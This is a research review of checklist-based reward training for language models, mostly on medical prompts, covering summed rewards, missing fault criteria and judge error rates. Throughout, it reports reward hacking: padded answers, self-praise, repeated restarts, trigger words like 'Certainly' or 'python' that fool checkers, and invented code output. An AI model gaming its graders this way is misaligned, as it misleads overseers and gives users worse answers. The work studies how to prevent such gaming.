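To test its argument, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on RubricHub's medical prompts with a summed reward. Each run lasted 300 steps, with Doubao-mini as the training judge, and the researchers repeated it with three random seeds. They then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each conversation, the same kind of checklist as in training. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which were not used in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the main reference judge, and two other models checked its results.

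| Policy | Judge of the results | Coverage, before → after | Appropriateness, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.6 → 32.1 | 54.1 → 26.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.4 → 36.4 | 62.5 → 29.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Doubao-lite | 38.1 → 55.8 | 78.0 → 69.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.6-luna | – | 33.7 → 14.4 |

Appropriateness fell under every judge, but the drop for the same policy ranged from 8 to 28 points. Doubao-lite, from the same family as the training judge, showed the smallest drop. Before training, Doubao-lite passed the model's answer and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it on 27.5% of the physicians' criteria. After training, this share rose to 44% to 46%. The policy had apparently become better at producing answers that one family of judges accepts, which is a different fault from earning points on easy criteria.

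The trained 4B policy wrote about 11,700 characters per answer, up from 3,000. It answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion concerns long or indirect referrals, which could distract the user from seeking care. In another answer, the instruction to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters. The policy still gave the essential advice, rather than dropping it for easy points, but buried it under other material.

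In repeat runs tested on 300 prompts, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 23.8, with most of the drop in the first 50 steps, when it reached 35.9. The simple model would predict something similar if the policy first amplified habits it already had, but the researchers did not trace which criteria improved in those steps.

The researchers also had judges compare answers without a checklist. Each judge saw the untrained and trained models' answers in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times. Among the medical pairs with a consistent preference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained 4B model's answer in 66%, and GPT-5.6-luna did in 94%. The judges' instructions mentioned unnecessary length, which put the trained model's answers at a disadvantage because they were four times as long.

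No physician graded the trained policies' answers. On HealthBench's own collection of physician-labelled responses, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians was 0.62, on a scale where the average physician scores 0.65 and GPT-4.1 scores 0.71. It matched the average physician on emergency referrals. It did worst on criteria about how complex a response should be, scoring 0.45 against the physicians' 0.57, and those criteria are closely related to the concern about very long answers.

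On MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test scored without a checklist, the 4B policy's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 62.6%, and the 8B policy's hardly changed. But in *RISE-RL*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) also trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's health prompts with a summed reward, using a different judge (gpt-oss-120b), and its MedQA accuracy rose from 64.8% to 68.4%. Summed rewards therefore don't always reduce a model's medical knowledge.

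### Editing answers before any training

If the sum favours easy additions, this should show in the reward before any training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical prompts, edited them in ways that imitate trained policies, and had the training judge score them again. The table gives the average change in the summed reward, on a scale of 100.

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward |
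|---|---|
| Name a concrete item from the checklist without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Meet a criterion only in part | +2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 |
| Recommend an unneeded high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |

Removing an answer's key advice and adding one name would raise its score by about six points. Deleting the advice changed the reward less than rewording did. These results show that an optimiser has to do little to raise the score. They can't be a side effect of training, because no training had taken place.

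However, the small penalty for deleting the key advice is not specific to sums. The researchers scored the same edits with six other versions of the reward, including whole-list scoring, and the deletion never lowered the score by more than 2.2 points. The judge may have found enough of the advice elsewhere in the answer, or the checklist may not have included it. The gain from naming an item is better evidence against the sum, because whole-list scoring reduced that gain from 7.3 points to 1.4.

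### Length, data and distance from the original model

To test whether long answers caused the problem, the researchers halved the maximum response length, which made the trained policy's answers 42% shorter. Appropriateness rose only slightly, from 26.0 to 27.1. They concluded that the problem shows up through length but that length isn't its cause. But the shortened answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the untrained model's average, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the policy kept to that model's length.

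A KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's word probabilities move away from the original model's, produced answers closer to that length. Weak penalties barely improved appropriateness. The strongest raised it to 49.3, with answers of about 4,100 characters. The researchers discount this result because the policy had almost stopped learning. Still, a developer might prefer this policy, because it kept about a third of the gain in coverage (1.8 out of 5.5 points) with only about a sixth of the loss in appropriateness (4.8 out of 28.1 points).

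The training data don't seem to be at fault. RubricHub also supplies example answers, each the highest-scoring of six attempts by its checklist. A 4B model trained to imitate these answers scored 66.3 on appropriateness, up from 54.1 before training. So picking the best of a few answers by checklist score did not lower appropriateness here, while hundreds of steps of reinforcement on such scores did. Imitation did, however, lower MedQA accuracy by 5.7 points.

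Changing the criteria's weights left appropriateness at 25.3, while combining the same criteria without scoring each one separately raised it to between 34.9 and 36.7. This comparison is the paper's main evidence that addition is at fault, but addition accounts for at most 40% of the loss in appropriateness. Even the better methods left the policy about 17 points below the untrained model.

### Four kinds of task

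The researchers repeated the experiment in science, dialogue and writing. For this comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged appropriateness in every domain with the same four questions: whether an answer deals with the main request first, suits the user's situation, leaves out unhelpful or repeated material, and separates what is known from what is uncertain. The table shows the changes after training next to the rewards for two edits to untrained answers. The last column shows the share of decided blind comparisons in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model.

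| Task | Change in appropriateness | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested substance | Untrained model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | +7.3 | +22.7 | 66% / 94% |
| Science | −11.2 | −0.8 | +10.8 | 1% / 90% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | +2.4 | +17.9 | 24% / 45% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +1.3 | +18.9 | 0% / 1% |

The argument about easy criteria fits science poorly. Science checklists include criteria such as deriving a threshold energy, which a policy can't meet just by mentioning the right term, and 195 of the 300 naming edits left the reward unchanged. The trained policy gave fuller answers and dealt with the main request about as often as before, but its answers were less focused. On one set of research questions, it passed the check against unhelpful or repeated material 35 to 36 percentage points less often. The two models that compared the answers disagreed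 on whether this made them worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna usually preferred the untrained model.

Writing is a clear exception. Its reward gave almost as much credit for unrequested material as the medical reward did, yet training improved the answers on every measure in the table. The researchers suggest that a writing policy may work extra material into the text instead of tacking it on, but they leave the question open. They also can't tell whether the differences between tasks come from the tasks themselves or from their checklists. Science had about 7.5 criteria per question, some with negative weights, while the other tasks had 27 to 32, all with positive weights.

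In all four tasks, the reward rose when the researchers added correct, relevant material that no criterion required. In medicine, adding such material raised the reward three times as much as naming an item did. Nothing on the checklists penalized this padding. When the researchers added one criterion to every medical checklist, requiring the policy to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking, appropriateness under the summed reward rose from 26.0 to 34.2. This was nearly as large a gain as they got by changing how the criteria combine.

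## The view that the fault lies in what the list leaves out

A checklist can penalize only the faults it lists. The medical checklists in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, for example, had no criterion against burying the key advice under material nobody asked for. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI had already argued in May 2026 that checklists mostly list what an answer should include and seldom what it should avoid. A policy can then gain points by adding material, even if the answer gets worse and the judge applies every criterion correctly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts more of the blame on adding up the criteria, because grouping the same criteria differently recovered about a third of the loss.

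### The same judges with and without the checklist

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with group comparison on RubricHub's prompts, 12,519 in medicine and 19,806 in science. In each field they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. They compared both judges with three reference judges that were not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The strong judge's verdicts matched the majority of these three about 92% of the time. The weak judge's matched 83% of the time in medicine and 76% in science. The weak judge's errors caused separate problems, so the argument about omissions rests mainly on the medical run with the strong judge.

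The reference judges compared the trained and untrained models' answers to 500 medical prompts. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklist, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Both comparisons produced a majority winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these the judges preferred the trained model with the checklist and the untrained model without it. The same three models judged both times, so a difference between judges can't explain the reversal.

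The judges without a checklist also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column gives the changes on HealthBench prompts, which were not used to train the policy.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
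| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

On the RubricHub prompts, training improved only completeness. A stronger judge reduced the loss in overall quality but did not eliminate it. GPT-5.4 rated overall quality in medicine 2.26 points lower after training with the weak judge and 0.95 points lower with the strong one. In science, the falls were 1.65 and 0.31 points. Despite that smaller fall, the science policy trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original.

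The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench. Judges without a checklist preferred the original on 57% of the 718 prompts where both comparisons had a majority winner. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's checklists, which give more weight to faults. That can't explain the smaller changes in the ratings, because those checklists weren't used in the training or the ratings. Length is a more likely reason, since answers grew 1.7-fold on HealthBench prompts and 2.8-fold on RubricHub's.

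The instructions for judging without a checklist may also have lowered the trained model's scores. Judges had to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalizes the trained model's typical fault.

### What the criteria ask for

To explain the reversal, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. A presence criterion rewards an answer for containing something, such as three symptoms or advice to see a doctor. An absence criterion rewards it for avoiding something, such as an incorrect statement or an invented eligibility rule. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified.

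| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Pass rate before training | Pass rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists particular items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Gives a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence criteria** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
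| Leaves out unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| **All absence criteria** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Scores on safety disclaimers improved most, by 35 points, and a policy can meet many of those criteria by ending every answer with a stock sentence. Scores on specific statements, which make up half the weight, improved by about 13 points. The small fall in absence criteria came entirely from unwanted content.

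The weights help to explain the difference. In the simple model of the previous section, the pressure on a criterion is its weight times p(1 − p), where p is its pass rate. At the average pass rates, presence criteria as a group get about eight times the pressure that absence criteria do. This alone would make absence criteria improve slowly, but it would not lower their pass rate. Their pass rate falls only if meeting them conflicts with something that earns more reward. Longer answers could create that conflict, because they have more chances both to meet presence criteria and to include something unwanted.

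The measurements fit this account. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues followed each prompt through training, comparing every measurement with that prompt's own average. The pass rate on presence criteria correlated with answer length (0.53) and, more weakly, with the number of incorrect claims (0.20), but not with the share of claims that were wrong (−0.01). The extra errors therefore seem to come from making more claims, not from each claim being less reliable. The pass rate on absence criteria had no relation to length.

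Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations don't establish a cause. Any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate when measured this way, even if neither affects the other. They also trained only one policy per configuration, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs. They suggest experiments to test the explanation directly, including adding criteria against particular faults and giving absence criteria more weight.

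### Why faults are hard to list

Someone with a good reference answer can turn each of its facts into a criterion. There is no similar source for faults, because an answer can be misleading, bloated, overconfident or subtly false in countless ways. RubricHub's method makes faults even harder to anticipate. Its models draft criteria from sample responses and refine them by comparing two strong ones, but those responses may not contain the faults that a smaller policy will develop. Some of those faults appear only once training starts to reward them. Viswanathan and colleagues, for example, added their criterion against irrelevant material after early policies had begun to write overviews instead of answers.

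A yes/no verdict is also a poor measure of how many faults an answer has. Suppose that each claim has a probability e of being false, independently of the others, and that one criterion of weight u requires the answer to contain no false claims. After n claims, making one more lowers the expected points by

$$u\,e\,(1-e)^n$$

The policy loses less by adding a doubtful claim to a long answer than to a short one. With e at 5%, the first claim lowers the expected reward by 0.05u, the twenty-first by 0.018u, and the sixty-first by only 0.002u, because by then the answer has almost certainly failed the criterion already. Each new claim may still meet another presence criterion.

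Medical educators have had a similar argument about practical examinations such as the OSCE, in which examiners score candidates on staged clinical problems. Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) put their conclusion in their title, *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*. *Competence by Design*, an article on high-stakes medical examinations, describes specialties that have moved from checklists to overall ratings in order to reward thoughtful answers over complete ones, though it adds that completeness may suit more junior learners. The evidence against checklists is mixed, however. At most stations in a later test of medical residents, checklist scores rose with years of training about as much as overall ratings did.

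### Writing criteria against faults

The obvious remedy is to add the missing prohibitions. Researchers at Meta did so in *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a test of instruction following and a training method. In early experiments, the model they were training, Llama 4 Maverick, added remarks such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!", and the judge gave it undeserved credit. The researchers then added two criteria to every training checklist. One requires a clean response without oddities such as lengthy self-evaluation, and the other requires a complete last sentence.

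He and colleagues report that these criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, and that the self-praise and overlong answers returned when they removed the criteria. They support this with an example rather than counts. The faults they targeted were also easy to name, since anyone can recognise self-praise or half a sentence. They also used an all-or-nothing reward, so a response that breaks either rule loses all of it. If the two rules were instead added up with eight other criteria of equal weight, breaking one would lose only a tenth of the total.

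Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, give prohibitions a separate place in the reward. They divide a checklist into required, bonus and penalty criteria and compute

$$r = s_{\text{required}} + \alpha\, s_{\text{bonus}} - \beta\,(1 - s_{\text{penalty}})$$

where each s is the share of criteria met in that group, and α and β set how much the bonuses and penalties count. They describe the penalty as punishing violations without rewarding mere avoidance. Under group comparison this distinction disappears, because only the difference between responses matters. The useful property is that a long list of required criteria can't dilute the penalties. With two penalty criteria and β at 0.5, one violation costs 0.25, however many facts the checklist asks for. As one of 22 equal criteria in an ordinary sum, it would cost 0.045.

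But they didn't test this in their instruction-following experiment, where they set α and β to zero and made every criterion required. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 tasks, each with 10 to 40 criteria written by experts. Its average pass rate on held-out tasks rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, and it also improved on two outside tests, AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge. To check for reward hacking, they compared pairs of responses from before and after training. They looked for responses that claimed to comply without really doing so, and for tricks that exploit the judge's biases, such as favoring long answers. They found no systematic decline in quality, but they give no figures for this check, and the results come from a single run.

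The checklists for their tasks may also leave out less. When a user asks for a schedule that satisfies 19 constraints, a checklist of those constraints covers much of what makes the answer good, while a user who asks a medical question specifies far less of what would make the answer good.

In October 2026, *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues) tested the remedy in a setting close to Mahmoud and colleagues' own, with the same policy and RubricHub's medical prompts. One version of the summed reward included two general criteria requiring that every part of the answer be necessary and that every claim be correct. In another, a language model raised the weights of the existing absence criteria. GPT-5.4 then compared each policy's answers with the untrained model's, using Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions and no checklist.

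| Training reward | Win rate against untrained model | Average length (characters) | Checklist score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 2,432 | 22.6 |
| Summed reward | 3.1% | 9,195 | 35.7 |
| Summed reward, two general criteria added | 4.3% | 8,457 | 37.6 |
| Summed reward, heavier absence criteria | 8.5% | 9,106 | 36.4 |
| Coverage and a separate score for faults listed per prompt | 20.7% | 6,748 | 38.0 |
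| Coverage and a check of every sentence | 68.0% | 3,533 | 32.5 |

Neither change to the summed reward helped much on these prompts. On HealthBench, the two general criteria did better, raising the win rate from 7.1% to 18.5%, but the policy still usually lost to the original. They did not improve the pass rate on RubricHub's own absence criteria, which was 40.4% before training, 37.2% after training on the ordinary sum, and 34.0% after training with the two criteria added.

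The wording of the criteria may be part of the reason. An 8,000-character answer will almost never contain only necessary sentences and correct claims. If all 16 responses to a prompt fail both criteria, comparing them on those criteria provides no training signal, and a response with half as much padding gets no extra credit.

One answer from the policy trained on the ordinary sum is an extreme example of this. A user asked whether allergies cause coughing and whether there was a medicine for it. The policy answered, signed off as "Qwen" and started again, three times over. It recommended the same antihistamine in four places before the text broke off. Each restart gave it another chance to meet a criterion it had missed, and the repetition did not lower its reward.

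### Checking every sentence

The most successful reward in the table, which Ryu and colleagues call FORK, doesn't require anyone to list the faults. A language model splits the answer into sentences, and the judge marks which ones help to meet each criterion. Each criterion has one point of credit, split equally among the sentences that help to meet it, so if five sentences repeat the same fact, each gets a fifth of a point. The judge then sets a threshold for the answer, and sentences with credit below it count as unnecessary. The judge also checks whether each sentence is factually correct.

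Precision, P, is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. Coverage, C, is the ordinary summed reward. In its basic form, FORK combines them as

$$R = \frac{2PC}{P + C}$$

Suppose an answer has 20 sentences, 10 of them necessary and correct, so its precision is 0.50. If its coverage is 0.35, its FORK reward is 0.41. The policy then adds ten more sentences, one that meets a new criterion and nine that are padding. Coverage rises to 0.38, so the summed reward would go up, but precision falls to 0.37 and the FORK reward falls to 0.37. The FORK reward keeps falling as padding accumulates, unlike the yes/no criterion against errors.

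The policy trained this way kept most of the gain in coverage and wrote answers less than half as long as those from the ordinary sum. In a version that gave coverage slightly more weight, the pass rate on absence criteria rose from 40.4% to 42.9%. These results support Mahmoud and colleagues' diagnosis that the reward did not penalize bad material, and suggest that a separate measure of precision works better than adding a few more criteria to the checklist. A simpler reward, based only on whether the judge preferred each answer to the untrained model's, won 65.4% of comparisons but raised the checklist score only to 27.5.

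FORK still depends on the checklist, because a sentence that helps with no criterion counts as unnecessary, even if it would help the user. Omissions from the checklist could therefore cause the opposite problem, teaching the policy to leave out good advice that nobody had listed. The ratings didn't show this. FORK's answers scored 5.73 for completeness, compared with 5.34 for the ordinary sum's. Necessity is also hard to judge. The training judge's verdicts on it correlated at only 0.53 with the majority view of three stronger models, compared with 0.72 for ordinary checklist verdicts.

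The ranking of these rewards depends heavily on what the final judge is told to value. When Ryu and colleagues used another team's instructions for the comparisons, the policy trained against faults listed per prompt won 88.6% of the time instead of 20.7%, slightly more than FORK's 84.8%. The policy's answers were the same under both sets of instructions, and nearly three times as long as the original model's. Ryu and colleagues didn't report how the ordinary summed reward did under the second set. Mahmoud and colleagues' figure of 78.4% in favour of the untrained model comes from the first set, so it might also be very different under the second.

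## Whether judge errors cancel or compound across criteria

A checklist reward can be wrong because the checklist omits a fault or because the judge makes an error. Summing the verdicts also sums the judge's errors. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but errors in the same direction accumulate, and the policy may learn to cause them.

### Errors that only weaken the signal

Let a be the judge's false-pass rate, the probability of a yes when the response doesn't meet the criterion. Let b be its false-fail rate, the probability of a no when the response does meet it. If the policy meets the criterion with probability p, the expected verdict is

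$$E[v] = p(1-b) + (1-p)a = a + p(1-a-b)$$

With a and b both at 10%, raising the pass rate from 20% to 30% raises the expected verdict from 0.26 to 0.34, so a true improvement of 0.10 appears as 0.08. The constant a is the same for every response, so it disappears when the training code subtracts the group's average, leaving the true signal multiplied by 1 − a − b. If that factor is positive and the same for every criterion, the summed reward still favours the same responses on average. If it is negative, training favours responses that fail, as *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows for a single yes/no reward.

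Judges usually err more on some criteria than on others. Each criterion then counts as if its weight were $w_k(1-a_k-b_k)$, where $a_k$ is its false-pass rate and $b_k$ its false-fail rate, so one with 40% false passes and 10% false fails loses half its weight. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a judge that accepted 10.4% of absent elements but rejected only 0.1% of present ones. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors.

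False passes and false fails can also do different amounts of harm. For a yes/no reward, *Rate or Fate?* derives the gap between the average advantages of good and bad responses as (1 − a − b)/σ, where a and b are the false-pass and false-fail rates and σ is the standard deviation of the verdicts. For a policy that succeeds 5% of the time, a perfect judge gives a gap of 4.6. A 10% false-fail rate reduces it to 4.3, but a 10% false-pass rate reduces it to 2.6, because false passes then outnumber real successes by almost two to one. For a policy that succeeds 95% of the time, false fails do more harm. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) added random errors to the rewards of a small mathematics model. The model's average score fell from 48.4 to 47.8 with 10% false fails and to 46.8 with 10% false passes.

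In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that random ones mostly slow learning. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after training without errors. Other models tolerate less, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics with a single pass/fail reward, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

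### How much averaging helps

A sum has an advantage over a single verdict, because random errors on many criteria partly cancel. If the judge reverses each verdict with probability f, and the errors on any two of K equally weighted criteria have correlation r, the standard deviation of the error in the reward is

$$\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{K}\,\big[1+(K-1)\,r\big]}$$

If a judge has a 10% chance of reversing each of 20 yes/no verdicts and its errors are independent, the standard deviation of the score is 0.067, slightly more than the 0.05 that one criterion is worth. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation is about 0.17, or three and a half criteria. This correlation is between errors in the same direction, as when a judge likes a response and gives it the benefit of the doubt on several criteria.

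A longer checklist hardly helps when the judge's errors are correlated. With 100 criteria, the typical error in the score would shrink to 0.03 if errors were independent, but would still be about 0.17 if they were correlated. Suppose one response truly meets two more of the 20 criteria than another. If ties are broken at random, the judge would prefer the worse response roughly 20% of the time with independent errors and 37% with correlated ones.

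A correlation of 0.3 is plausible when the judge evaluates the whole list in one call, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, because one overall impression can affect every verdict. Psychologists call this a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in essay scoring as the correlation that remains between scores for different qualities after accounting for how good the essay is. It averaged about 0.26 for the language-model judges. For human raters, it ranged from 0 to 0.59 depending on how the scores were calibrated, so neither result applies directly to yes/no checklists.

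Judging each criterion in a separate call may help. *RubricEval* (2026), a test of 3,486 single-criterion judgments on instruction following, found this more accurate than judging the whole list at once, although GPT-4o still scored only 56% on the harder cases. Mahmoud and colleagues made the same change on medical answers, and the judge's agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 points. Neither result shows how much separate calls reduce the correlation between errors.

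Adding more judges may not cancel the errors either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language-model judges with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Three language models judged the cases behind Jev's 84 most confident errors on graded criteria. They gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. The pattern held whether the models judged criteria separately or together. Human raters had disagreed among themselves in many of these cases, so some of the "errors" may be defensible.

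Errors do cancel when the judge wrongly passes the same criterion for every response in a group, because the advantages don't change. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) finds that errors in checking mathematics answers cluster within groups, and suggests that they mainly make whole groups uniformly right or wrong. Such a group drops out of training if the reward is a single pass/fail, but only the affected criterion drops out if the reward is a sum.

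### When every verdict has to be right

An all-or-nothing reward has no averaging to protect it. If a response truly meets ten criteria and the judge wrongly fails each one 5% of the time, independently, the probability of ten yeses is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

With ten criteria, about 40% of perfect responses would therefore get a reward of 0, and with twenty criteria, 64% would. A summed reward would give perfect responses 0.95 on average with ten criteria, with a standard deviation of only 0.07.

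In return, responses that miss a criterion rarely get the full reward. If the judge also wrongly passes unmet criteria 5% of the time, a response that misses one of the ten gets the full reward about 3% of the time, and one that misses two gets it about 0.2% of the time.

Correlated errors make a sum noisier, but they can make an all-or-nothing reward more reliable for good responses. If the false fails always occurred together, 95% of perfect responses would get the reward instead of 60%. But if the false passes always occurred together, a response that met none of the ten criteria would get the full reward 5% of the time instead of almost never.

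He and colleagues suggested that a fractional reward might be noisier than an all-or-nothing one, because the judge isn't perfectly accurate on every criterion. But if the errors are independent, the all-or-nothing reward should be noisier, since a single false fail removes all of it. Their suggestion is more plausible if most of the errors are false passes, which raise the fractional reward but seldom make a response pass every criterion.

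### Errors the policy can learn to cause

So far, the error rates have not depended on how the policy writes. Suppose instead that some habit, such as stating everything confidently, raises the false-pass rate on each criterion by $\Delta a_k$. If the habit changes nothing else, the expected reward rises by

$$\frac{1}{W}\sum_k w_k\,(1-p_k)\,\Delta a_k$$

where W is again the total weight. With 20 equal criteria that the policy meets 30% of the time, a habit that raises false passes from 10% to 20% adds 0.07 to the reward. If the judge also makes 10% false fails, truly meeting one more criterion adds only 0.04. Making the checklist longer doesn't reduce the gain from the habit, because the habit works on every item. The gain is largest on difficult checklists, where the policy has the most unmet criteria to be wrongly credited for.

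Some judges have very crude weaknesses of this kind. Gupta and Joshi describe judges that approve a response consisting only of a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought Process:". In one training run against such a judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became that phrase. That judge compared answers with a known correct one rather than applying a checklist.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested which errors a model learns to exploit. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, using an exact checker with planted errors. Random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. When the checker marked every correct answer written in English as wrong, one model learned to answer in Chinese and the other added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic.

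False passes had more lasting effects. With an exact checker, one model reached 85.6% accuracy. When any response containing "Certainly" passed, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model put the word at the start of otherwise normal reasoning, which removed most of the incentive to improve. When the word that earned a pass was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model began writing code and inventing the code's output instead of calculating.

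Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how common each behaviour is at the start and whether it accompanies correct answers. A common behaviour that accompanies wrong answers does the most damage. The checker's initial error rate predicted the damage poorly. A checker that accepted wrong answers within some distance on either side of the true value did less damage than one that accepted them on only one side, even though the one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers. With the one-sided checker, the policy learned to aim too high or too low.

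### Training against a weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues provide the closest evidence about real checklists. Before choosing judges for their medical and science runs, they compared several models with the majority verdict of the three reference judges. The figures are percentages of all verdicts.

| Judge | Agreement: medicine | Agreement: science | False passes: medicine | False passes: science | False fails: medicine | False fails: science |
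|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

For each judge, the three figures for a field add up to about 100, so the false passes and false fails are percentages of all criteria, not the rates a and b. We can roughly convert them using the reference judges' scores for the untrained policy, which were about 25% of the possible reward in medicine and 30% in science. If the policy met about those shares of the criteria, the weak judge wrongly passed 14% of unmet medical criteria (10.3/75) and wrongly failed 27% of met ones (6.8/25). In science, its rates were about 28% and 15%. The factor 1 − a − b is then a little under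 0.6 for the weak judge and a little over 0.8 for the strong one.

The weak judge's errors changed during training. Constant errors would have weakened the training signal by about 30% but left what the model learned roughly the same. In medicine, the reference judges' reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's scores kept rising. HealthBench scores also peaked early, at 0.293 after 200 steps, and fell to 0.277. Under the strong judge, they reached 0.319 after 350 steps and stayed near that level.

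To follow the judge's mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues scored 300 test prompts in each field every 25 steps. They looked at criteria that the training judge had failed at the previous check and now passed, and defined

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new passes that all three reference judges reject}}{\text{weight of all new passes}}$$

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
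| Weak | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

This rate can include ordinary judge errors, because an imperfect judge wrongly passes some criteria even if the policy exploits nothing. By the same rough conversion, about a third of the weak judge's yes verdicts on the untrained medical policy were already wrong, so the first figure of 39% is close to what its ordinary errors would produce. About one in six of the strong judge's yes verdicts were wrong, which is also close to its medical exploitation rate.

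The rise under the weak judge is better evidence that the policy was learning to cause errors. Part of the rise may come from slowing progress, because when fewer of the new passes are genuine, the share of wrong ones grows even if their number doesn't. But this can't explain why the weak judge's total score kept climbing after the reference judges' scores had stopped. In larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the medical rate again rose by about 25 points.

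The reference judges also make errors. On a separate set of answers with verdicts from human experts, they scored 79 to 81 on macro-F1, which measures agreement on both passes and fails and has a maximum of 100. The strong training judge scored 80, so it agreed with the experts as well as the reference judges did. The weak one scored 75 to 76. If the training judge and the reference judges all credit the same mistake, as Rao and Callison-Burch's results suggest they often might, the exploitation rate does not count it.

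### What the judge gets wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong passes from the four runs. GPT-5.4 described why the judge was wrong in each case, without naming the subject, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types.

Partial satisfaction, where the judge passes a response that meets only some parts of a criterion, made up 36.0% of the cases. In one case, a criterion required at least three distinct items, each with an explanation, and the judge accepted several examples without checking for the explanations.

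In another 34.6%, the judge treated something the response only implied as if the response had stated it. For example, one criterion required the response to explain why a recommendation was necessary, and the judge passed a response that made the recommendation without explaining why it was necessary.

In the remaining 29.4%, the judge matched too loosely, accepting a related idea or merely the right topic. In the chest-pain checklist, it might accept "see a doctor soon" as an instruction to call emergency services.

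The weak judge made about seven times as many wrong passes as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. The policy seems to have produced more of the near misses that both judges tend to accept, rather than finding a new way to earn wrong passes. This makes correlated errors more likely, because a long answer that mentions every topic without making precise claims could earn several wrong passes at once.

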